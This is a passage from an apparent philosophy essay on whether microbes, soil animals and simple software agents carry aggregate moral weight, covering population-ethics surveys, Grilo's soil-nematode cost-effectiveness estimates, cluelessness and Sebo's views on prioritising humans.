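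Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's objection to Sebo is stronger, because he takes aggregation seriously. In *The Moral Circle*, he treats several views as possibly correct, including that insects and perhaps microbes matter, that every being that matters has an equal stake in life, and that welfare adds up across individuals. Together, these views imply that we should steer a runaway trolley towards a human stranger to save two ants, and that taking antibiotics is monstrous. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong admit that each view can be possible without it being a serious possibility that all of them are true. For example, if four independent views each have a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is less than 1%.

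Sebo says he needn't devote his life to caring for the microbes in his body, but critics can't see what in his principles justifies this. They argue that if other animals' interests vastly outweigh ours, his advice that humans should prioritise themselves somewhat less is far too mild. They compare it to advising a slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often.

In a September 2025 draft, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong took no stand on whether to accept the radical result or reject the principles that lead to it. In the version published in April 2026, they say they disagree with each other. One is tempted to conclude that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather replace or qualify any principle that implies this.

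### What people say in experiments

Psychologists have only recently begun asking the public about such questions. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who judged populations that differed in size and happiness. Participants cared about both total and average welfare. Their concern for the average even led them to prefer adding suffering people to a miserable world, provided the newcomers suffered less than those already there. When prompted to reflect, participants leaned more towards the population with the better total. They also thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones.

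These results offer some support for the total view, but they also show that people's first answers are unstable and can favour options most philosophers reject. David Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the research, called it a strong start that needs more work before anyone can be confident about what people generally think.

Participants also wanted more happy than unhappy people before they would call a population good overall. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people asked about creating a new world required, on average, about a hundred happy people for each unhappy one. If this meant that suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness, and if microbes' lives were mostly suffering, the break-even weight would fall from 8 × 10^-21 to 8 × 10^-23, which would strengthen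 the case for microbes.

Earlier studies show how hard it is to ask these questions well. Caviola and colleagues describe one in which most participants preferred one person at level 5 on a happiness scale to fifteen people at level 1. The researchers had labelled level 1 "very sad", so participants may have thought the fifteen lives were bad, rather than refusing to add up small amounts of happiness. If so, the total view agrees with them. In a pilot study with only 14 participants, nobody would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All but one said that no number of others would be enough. But they may have been unwilling to hurt someone themselves, even if they thought the outcome would be better.

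Researchers have also tested how many animals people think outweigh a human. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked 622 children and adults whether to save humans or various numbers of dogs or pigs. Nearly all the adults would save one human rather than a hundred of either animal, while most of the children, aged five to nine, would save ten pigs rather than one human. The age difference suggests that people learn to put humans first. In *Humans First* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues found that most participants favoured humans even over animals with equal or greater mental capacities, so these choices don't simply reflect how much people think an animal can feel.

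None of this shows whether people think animals' interests add up. An adult who saves one human rather than a hundred pigs may think that no number of pigs would be enough, or that a pig has a thousandth of a human's weight, so a thousand pigs would equal one human. To tell these views apart, researchers would have to offer more than a thousand pigs. For bacteria with a weight of 10^-18, they would have to offer more than 10^18 for each human, and participants would probably react to 10^18 and 10^28 in the same way.

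Experiments with small numbers could still test the premises one at a time. Researchers could ask people whether saving a second group of ten animals does as much good as saving the first, and whether their answer changes when a million others are already safe. If people consistently said that each group counts equally, that would be some evidence that they accept addition over that range. Extending addition to numbers 10^24 times larger would still need a separate argument.

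## What follows for choices people can make

Even if microbes have more total moral weight than humanity, a doctor deciding whether to prescribe an antibiotic still needs to know how many microbes the drug would affect and how much each would lose. A group's total weight is only an upper limit on how much a choice could matter for that group, and most choices come nowhere near it.

### The effect of a single act

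We can write the effect of an act on a class of beings as a product:

effect = number of individuals affected × weight of one × average change

The average change ranges from −1, if each individual loses as much as it could, to 1, if each gains as much as it could. If we doubt that the individuals matter at all, we also multiply by the probability that they do.

At a weight of 10^-18 each, all microbes together outweigh humanity 125 to one. A course of antibiotics might kill 50 trillion bacteria in a patient's gut. Even if each bacterium loses everything, the total loss is 5 × 10^13 × 10^-18, or 0.00005 of a human life, which is about a day and a half out of eighty years. If the drug adds a week to the patient's life, it is worth taking even on the total view. To matter as much as saving one human life, an act would have to make the largest possible difference to 10^18 bacteria, or a thousandth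 of that difference to 10^21.

In the small-chance form, the same expected loss comes from a 10^-18 chance that the drug does as much harm as killing 50 trillion people.

### Food and replacement

Killing bacteria rarely lowers their number for long, because food limits most populations. If a disinfectant kills 99.9% of the bacteria on a surface, the survivors need ten doublings to restore the old number, which takes ten hours at one doubling an hour.

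Tomasik points out that deodorant kills bacteria that feed on sweat, but the sweat then washes down the drain, where other bacteria eat it. He wonders whether antibacterial soap also kills bacteria in septic tanks and sewage works and leaves their food for new ones. He thinks killing bacteria early usually increases the number of deaths but leaves the amount of bacterial life about the same. If so, it matters only if dying is itself bad for a bacterium.

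A change in the food supply has a more lasting effect. One of Tomasik's examples is cremation, which burns a body before bacteria can eat it. Suppose a tenth of a 60-kilogram body would otherwise have become bacteria of 10^-12 grams each. Cremation then prevents 6 × 10^15 bacterial lives, which at a weight of 10^-18 each amount to about six months of a human life.

Oil spills give bacteria far more food. Tomasik quotes an estimate that ocean bacteria turned millions of barrels of spilled oil into about 10^23 cells. At the same weight, those cells count for as much as 100,000 human lives. On the total view, the spill could be an enormous benefit or a catastrophe, depending on whether life is good or bad for a bacterium.

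### What would be good for a bacterium

On a sentience-based view, whether it is good or bad for more bacteria to exist depends on whether a bacterium that felt anything would feel more pleasure than pain, and nobody knows how to find that out.

On an agency-based view, we can at least observe what bacteria do, but we still have to decide which activity counts as the benefit. It could be staying alive, dividing, or reaching whatever they swim towards. We would judge the same events differently depending on which we chose.

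| Event | If survival is the benefit | If division is the benefit | If reaching food is the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing that keeps the cells alive | Neutral or good | Bad | Bad |
| An antibiotic that stops growth without killing | Neutral | Bad | Neutral |
| A burst of sugar, then a famine | Bad for those that starve | Good while it lasts | Good while it lasts |

Cells deep underground divide far more rarely than those near the ocean surface. The deep cells are doing very well if survival is what benefits a bacterium, but terribly if division is. Further study of the cells wouldn't settle which of these benefits a bacterium, because people who disagree about that can still agree about everything the cells do.

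We would also need to know at what point a bacterium's life becomes better for it than not existing. A vet can sometimes judge that a dog would be better off dead, but there may be no fact about whether a bacterium would be. In that case, we couldn't say whether adding bacteria makes the world better or worse, though we could still say that an existing bacterium does better with more sugar. But a creature that had one slight pleasure and no pain would have a slightly good life, however small its welfare range.

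### When ignorance cancels out

We can sometimes ignore an effect because we have no idea whether it is good or bad. In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Helping someone across the road delays a few drivers. That delay may change which children they later conceive, and a descendant of one of those children may do great good or harm. But for every way that helping could lead to disaster, there is an equally likely way that not helping could. These possibilities cancel, so we can decide by the effects we can foresee. Many of our effects on bacteria are like this. Walking on the left side of a path crushes some and spares others, and we have no reason to think the right side would be better.

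Greaves contrasts this with complex cluelessness, in which we have substantial reasons on both sides that don't mirror each other. For example, we can predict that the oil spill will add a vast number of bacteria. Their lives may be bad because so many will starve when the oil runs out, or good because food is plentiful until then. These considerations may not be equally strong.

Suppose the new bacteria's lives are worth either plus or minus 100,000 human lives in total. If the two are equally likely, the expected effect is zero. If we think the lives are 51% likely to be good, the expected effect is a gain of 2,000 human lives, and at 49% it is a loss of 2,000. The expected effect is smaller than ten lives in either direction only if our probability is within 0.00005 of one half. Nobody could defend a probability that precise, so we can't assume that the effects cancel.

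Some people choose to work on animal welfare because they think the distant future is too hard to predict. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare* that we may be clueless about even the near-term effects of many efforts to help animals.

### Soil animals and charity evaluation

Since 2025, people who compare charities have argued about whether to count effects on soil animals. These animals are more than minimal agents, but the dispute is the closest anyone has come to acting on an argument like the one about microbes.

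Grilo (2025) claims in *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* that most charities affect soil animals far more than they affect the people or animals they aim to help. Anything that changes how much food people eat also changes how much land farmers use, and he estimates that cropland holds fewer soil animals than most of the land it replaces.

He multiplies three figures to estimate the welfare of nematodes. He puts their number at 4.89 × 10^20. He gives each one 6.68 × 10^-6 of a human's welfare range, which he gets by scaling down Rethink Priorities' figure for silkworms using neuron counts. He also assumes that the average nematode has a bad life, with welfare at −67% of a fully healthy nematode's. The result is −306,000 times the yearly welfare of all humans. For mites it is −14,200 times, and for springtails −10,600 times.

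On these figures, replacing a square metre of tropical grassland with crops removes 1.73 million soil animals, and each year without them does as much good as about eight years of healthy human life. The table applies the method to several programmes. GiveWell recommends charities, mostly ones that save lives in poor countries. Veganuary encourages people to eat vegan in January, and School Plates promotes plant-based meals in British schools and universities.

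| Programme | Change in cropland per dollar, in square metres for a year | Effect on soil animals as a multiple of the effect on those it aims to help |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's top charities | +137 | +90,300 |
| Campaigns for chickens raised for meat | +94 | +458 |
| Campaigns for cage-free eggs | +16 | +29 |
| Veganuary, 2024 | −25 | −3,690 |
| School Plates, 2023 | −610 | −5,590 |

In Grilo's estimates, saving a human life is good mainly because the person will need farmland, and promoting vegan food is harmful because it frees land for nematodes. He even remarks that someone buying beef to help would ideally throw it in the bin, since giving it away would tend to reduce how much the recipient buys. In another post, *Animal farming impacts soil nematodes, mites, and springtails*, he recommended donating to a fund that supports health policy because he expected it to reduce the total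 time that soil animals spend alive.

In *Debate*, Grilo (2025) then challenged four organisations that use Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges, including Rethink Priorities itself, to count these effects or explain why they don't. Joey Savoie, who runs the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, had already told him that such estimates were not robust enough to change his mind. Savoie cited Karnofsky's argument that we shouldn't take expected-value estimates literally when the evidence behind them is weak. Grilo replied that weak evidence should still change our views a lot if we were very unsure to begin with.

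Fischer answered that people can use the welfare ranges without maximising expected value, and that his team built its models for animals with good evidence of sentience. Laura Duffy, also of Rethink Priorities, explained that the 6.8% chance of sentience Grilo had quoted for nematodes depended heavily on her own off-the-cuff reading of "probably not sentient" as 10–35%. Others in the assessment had given figures below 1% or 2%. She now thinks a lower number is more appropriate.

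These are good reasons not to treat the figures as Rethink Priorities' own view, but they don't bring the nematodes' total below humanity's. If such corrections cut Grilo's estimate a hundredfold, the nematodes' total would still be about 3,000 times humanity's. People who want to disregard that total altogether need a threshold for sentience or a rule for discounting small probabilities.

The sign of these estimates is much less certain than their size. The figure of −67% came from Gemini, Google's AI model. When Toby Crisford, a reader of Grilo's post, put the same question to ChatGPT, it gave positive values for all three groups of animals. Those values would reverse every entry in the last column of the table. Crisford worried that each new piece of information could swing us from wanting to destroy nature to wanting to destroy humanity. Grilo answered that he was recommending small changes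 and that most people who work on wild animal welfare would also guess that these lives are bad. But he puts the probability that a nematode's life is bad at only 58.7%, and raising the average of his distribution by less than a quarter of a standard deviation would make it positive.

The number of animals lost to farming is also uncertain. Grilo had usable measurements of mites and springtails for each type of land, but not of nematodes, so he estimated nematode density everywhere by multiplying the density of mites and springtails by 51.5. About 93% of the estimated benefit of replacing tropical grassland comes from nematodes, so the estimate depends on nematode numbers falling in the same proportion as those of mites and springtails.

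Grilo gives a good reason not to ignore soil animals merely because a programme might either help or harm them: the expected effect on them is zero only if the expected gains and losses balance. Suppose a programme is certain to give farmed animals one year of healthy life. It also has a 30% chance of taking 1,000 such years from soil animals, a 20% chance of giving them 1,000, and a 50% chance of affecting them negligibly. The expected result is a net loss of 99 years.

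The difficulty is that nobody can say whether they balance. Michael St. Jules, in the discussion of Grilo's estimates, suggests using a range of probabilities, such as 40% to 70%, for the claim that these lives are bad. He describes three ways to choose when the range lies on both sides of one half:

- Someone who dislikes the possibility of having done harm would avoid large effects on soil animals in either direction, or pair programmes whose effects offset each other.
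- Someone who cares most about how bad the world might be would reduce the number of soil animals, because the worst case is that they feel a great deal and live horribly.
- Someone could hold that a change in their number makes things neither better nor worse overall, and decide by the other effects.

St. Jules also points out that people who keep funding vegan campaigns need a reason to count the effects on farmed animals but not the larger effects on soil animals. Being unsure about the soil animals isn't a sufficient reason.

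Grilo has since moved away from recommending changes in land use. The EA Forum's *Soil invertebrates*, a summary he last edited in April 2026, reports that he now favours research into how to improve these animals' welfare. Such research is less promising for bacteria on an agency-based view, because the main doubt there is about what counts as a benefit to them.

### Agents whose number people choose

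People have far more control over software agents than over bacteria. A designer decides what an agent pursues, and an operator decides how many copies to run and when to stop them. A single decision can therefore change the welfare of every agent in the class by the maximum amount, so its effect can be close to the class's total.

That total may be small. The machine described earlier has room for 800 million agents of 100 bytes each. If each agent had a millionth of a human's moral weight, together they would have as much weight as 800 people, and switching the machine off could be a serious matter. At the weight of 10^-18 used for microbes, they would have less than a billionth of one person's weight. Even the agents on ten million such machines would have less than a hundredth of a person's weight, so the operator could switch them all off to give someone a few more months of life.

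A deleted program isn't replaced naturally, as a dead bacterium is, but customer demand may lead to its replacement. If one company runs fewer agents, people who want the work done may pay a competitor to run them. One company's decision may therefore change the total number of agents very little, while an industry-wide rule could change it a great deal.

A designer also has some control over whether agents do well or badly. If reaching a goal is the benefit, an agent with an easy goal does better than one with an impossible goal, and stopping an agent after it reaches its goal does it no harm. If survival is the benefit, stopping an agent is bad for it at any time, though the operator could save its state and run it again later. When such precautions are easy, an operator can take them without deciding which view is right. But if easily satisfied agents counted for much, anyone could add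 enormous value to the world by running programs whose score always goes up. People who find that absurd have a reason to give such agents very little weight, or to deny that reaching a goal is always a benefit.

### Sebo's scenarios and his way out

Sebo describes two situations in which the rebugnant conclusion could matter in practice. The first is climate change. Warmer climates tend to favour small animals, which can spread north and south, and to make some larger animals shrink. A hotter world might contain more animals and more welfare in total, but less welfare per animal. This would count in favour of climate change if small animals have good lives, and against it if they have bad ones. Sebo stresses that this is only a possibility. But if the small animals had more expected welfare than humans and other large animals, the value of climate change in that period would depend mainly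 on them.

He adds that climate change makes it less likely that humanity will survive to spread good lives beyond Earth. A utilitarian could oppose climate change for that reason, even if it increased total welfare in the short term. That argument would rest on the welfare of beings in the far future, who may be nothing like us.

In the second scenario, humanity survives and expands into space. People could build space stations and make other planets habitable for biological minds, or they could build huge solar-powered networks of artificial minds. Sebo thinks the artificial approach could plausibly produce a much larger population with better lives. Each artificial mind might be less likely to be sentient than a biological one, and have less capacity for welfare, but their numbers could more than make up for both. Like Shulman and Bostrom, he doubts that minds of our size would be the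 best ones to create.

He still thinks utilitarians may be able to put humans first in many choices for now, partly because we know how to improve the lives of humans and other large animals but know very little about helping small ones. He accepts that research on nematodes could remove much of this excuse, and then their numbers would count in full. He thinks we can leave microbes out of the calculation if we have no knowledge or power to help them, but if we have even a little, we must include them, and they may or may not change the answer.

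Another reason to give people priority is that humanity's future will probably determine how many sentient beings ever exist and how well they live. Helping people now may therefore be the best way to help everyone else later. This reason would weaken if humanity's survival became secure, or if helping humans stopped being a good way to help everyone else. It also depends on what people can do for other beings, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks a human life matters more in itself than microbes do.

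Sebo also thinks utilitarians should respect rights and care about relationships in practice, instead of making high-stakes decisions by adding up welfare alone. This advice could still apply even if we come to understand nematodes, since people will probably always make mistakes when they calculate. But for a utilitarian, rights are worth respecting because doing so leads to more welfare in the long run. If respecting human rights clearly reduced the welfare of a vast digital population, utilitarians would lose that reason to respect them.

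So most of the protection that Sebo offers humans depends on facts that could change. The replacement of dead bacteria by new ones is a more lasting protection, because it depends on the food supply, but it covers only choices that leave that supply alone. Someone who seeds a lifeless planet with microbes creates the entire population, and can't say that other microbes would have lived there anyway.
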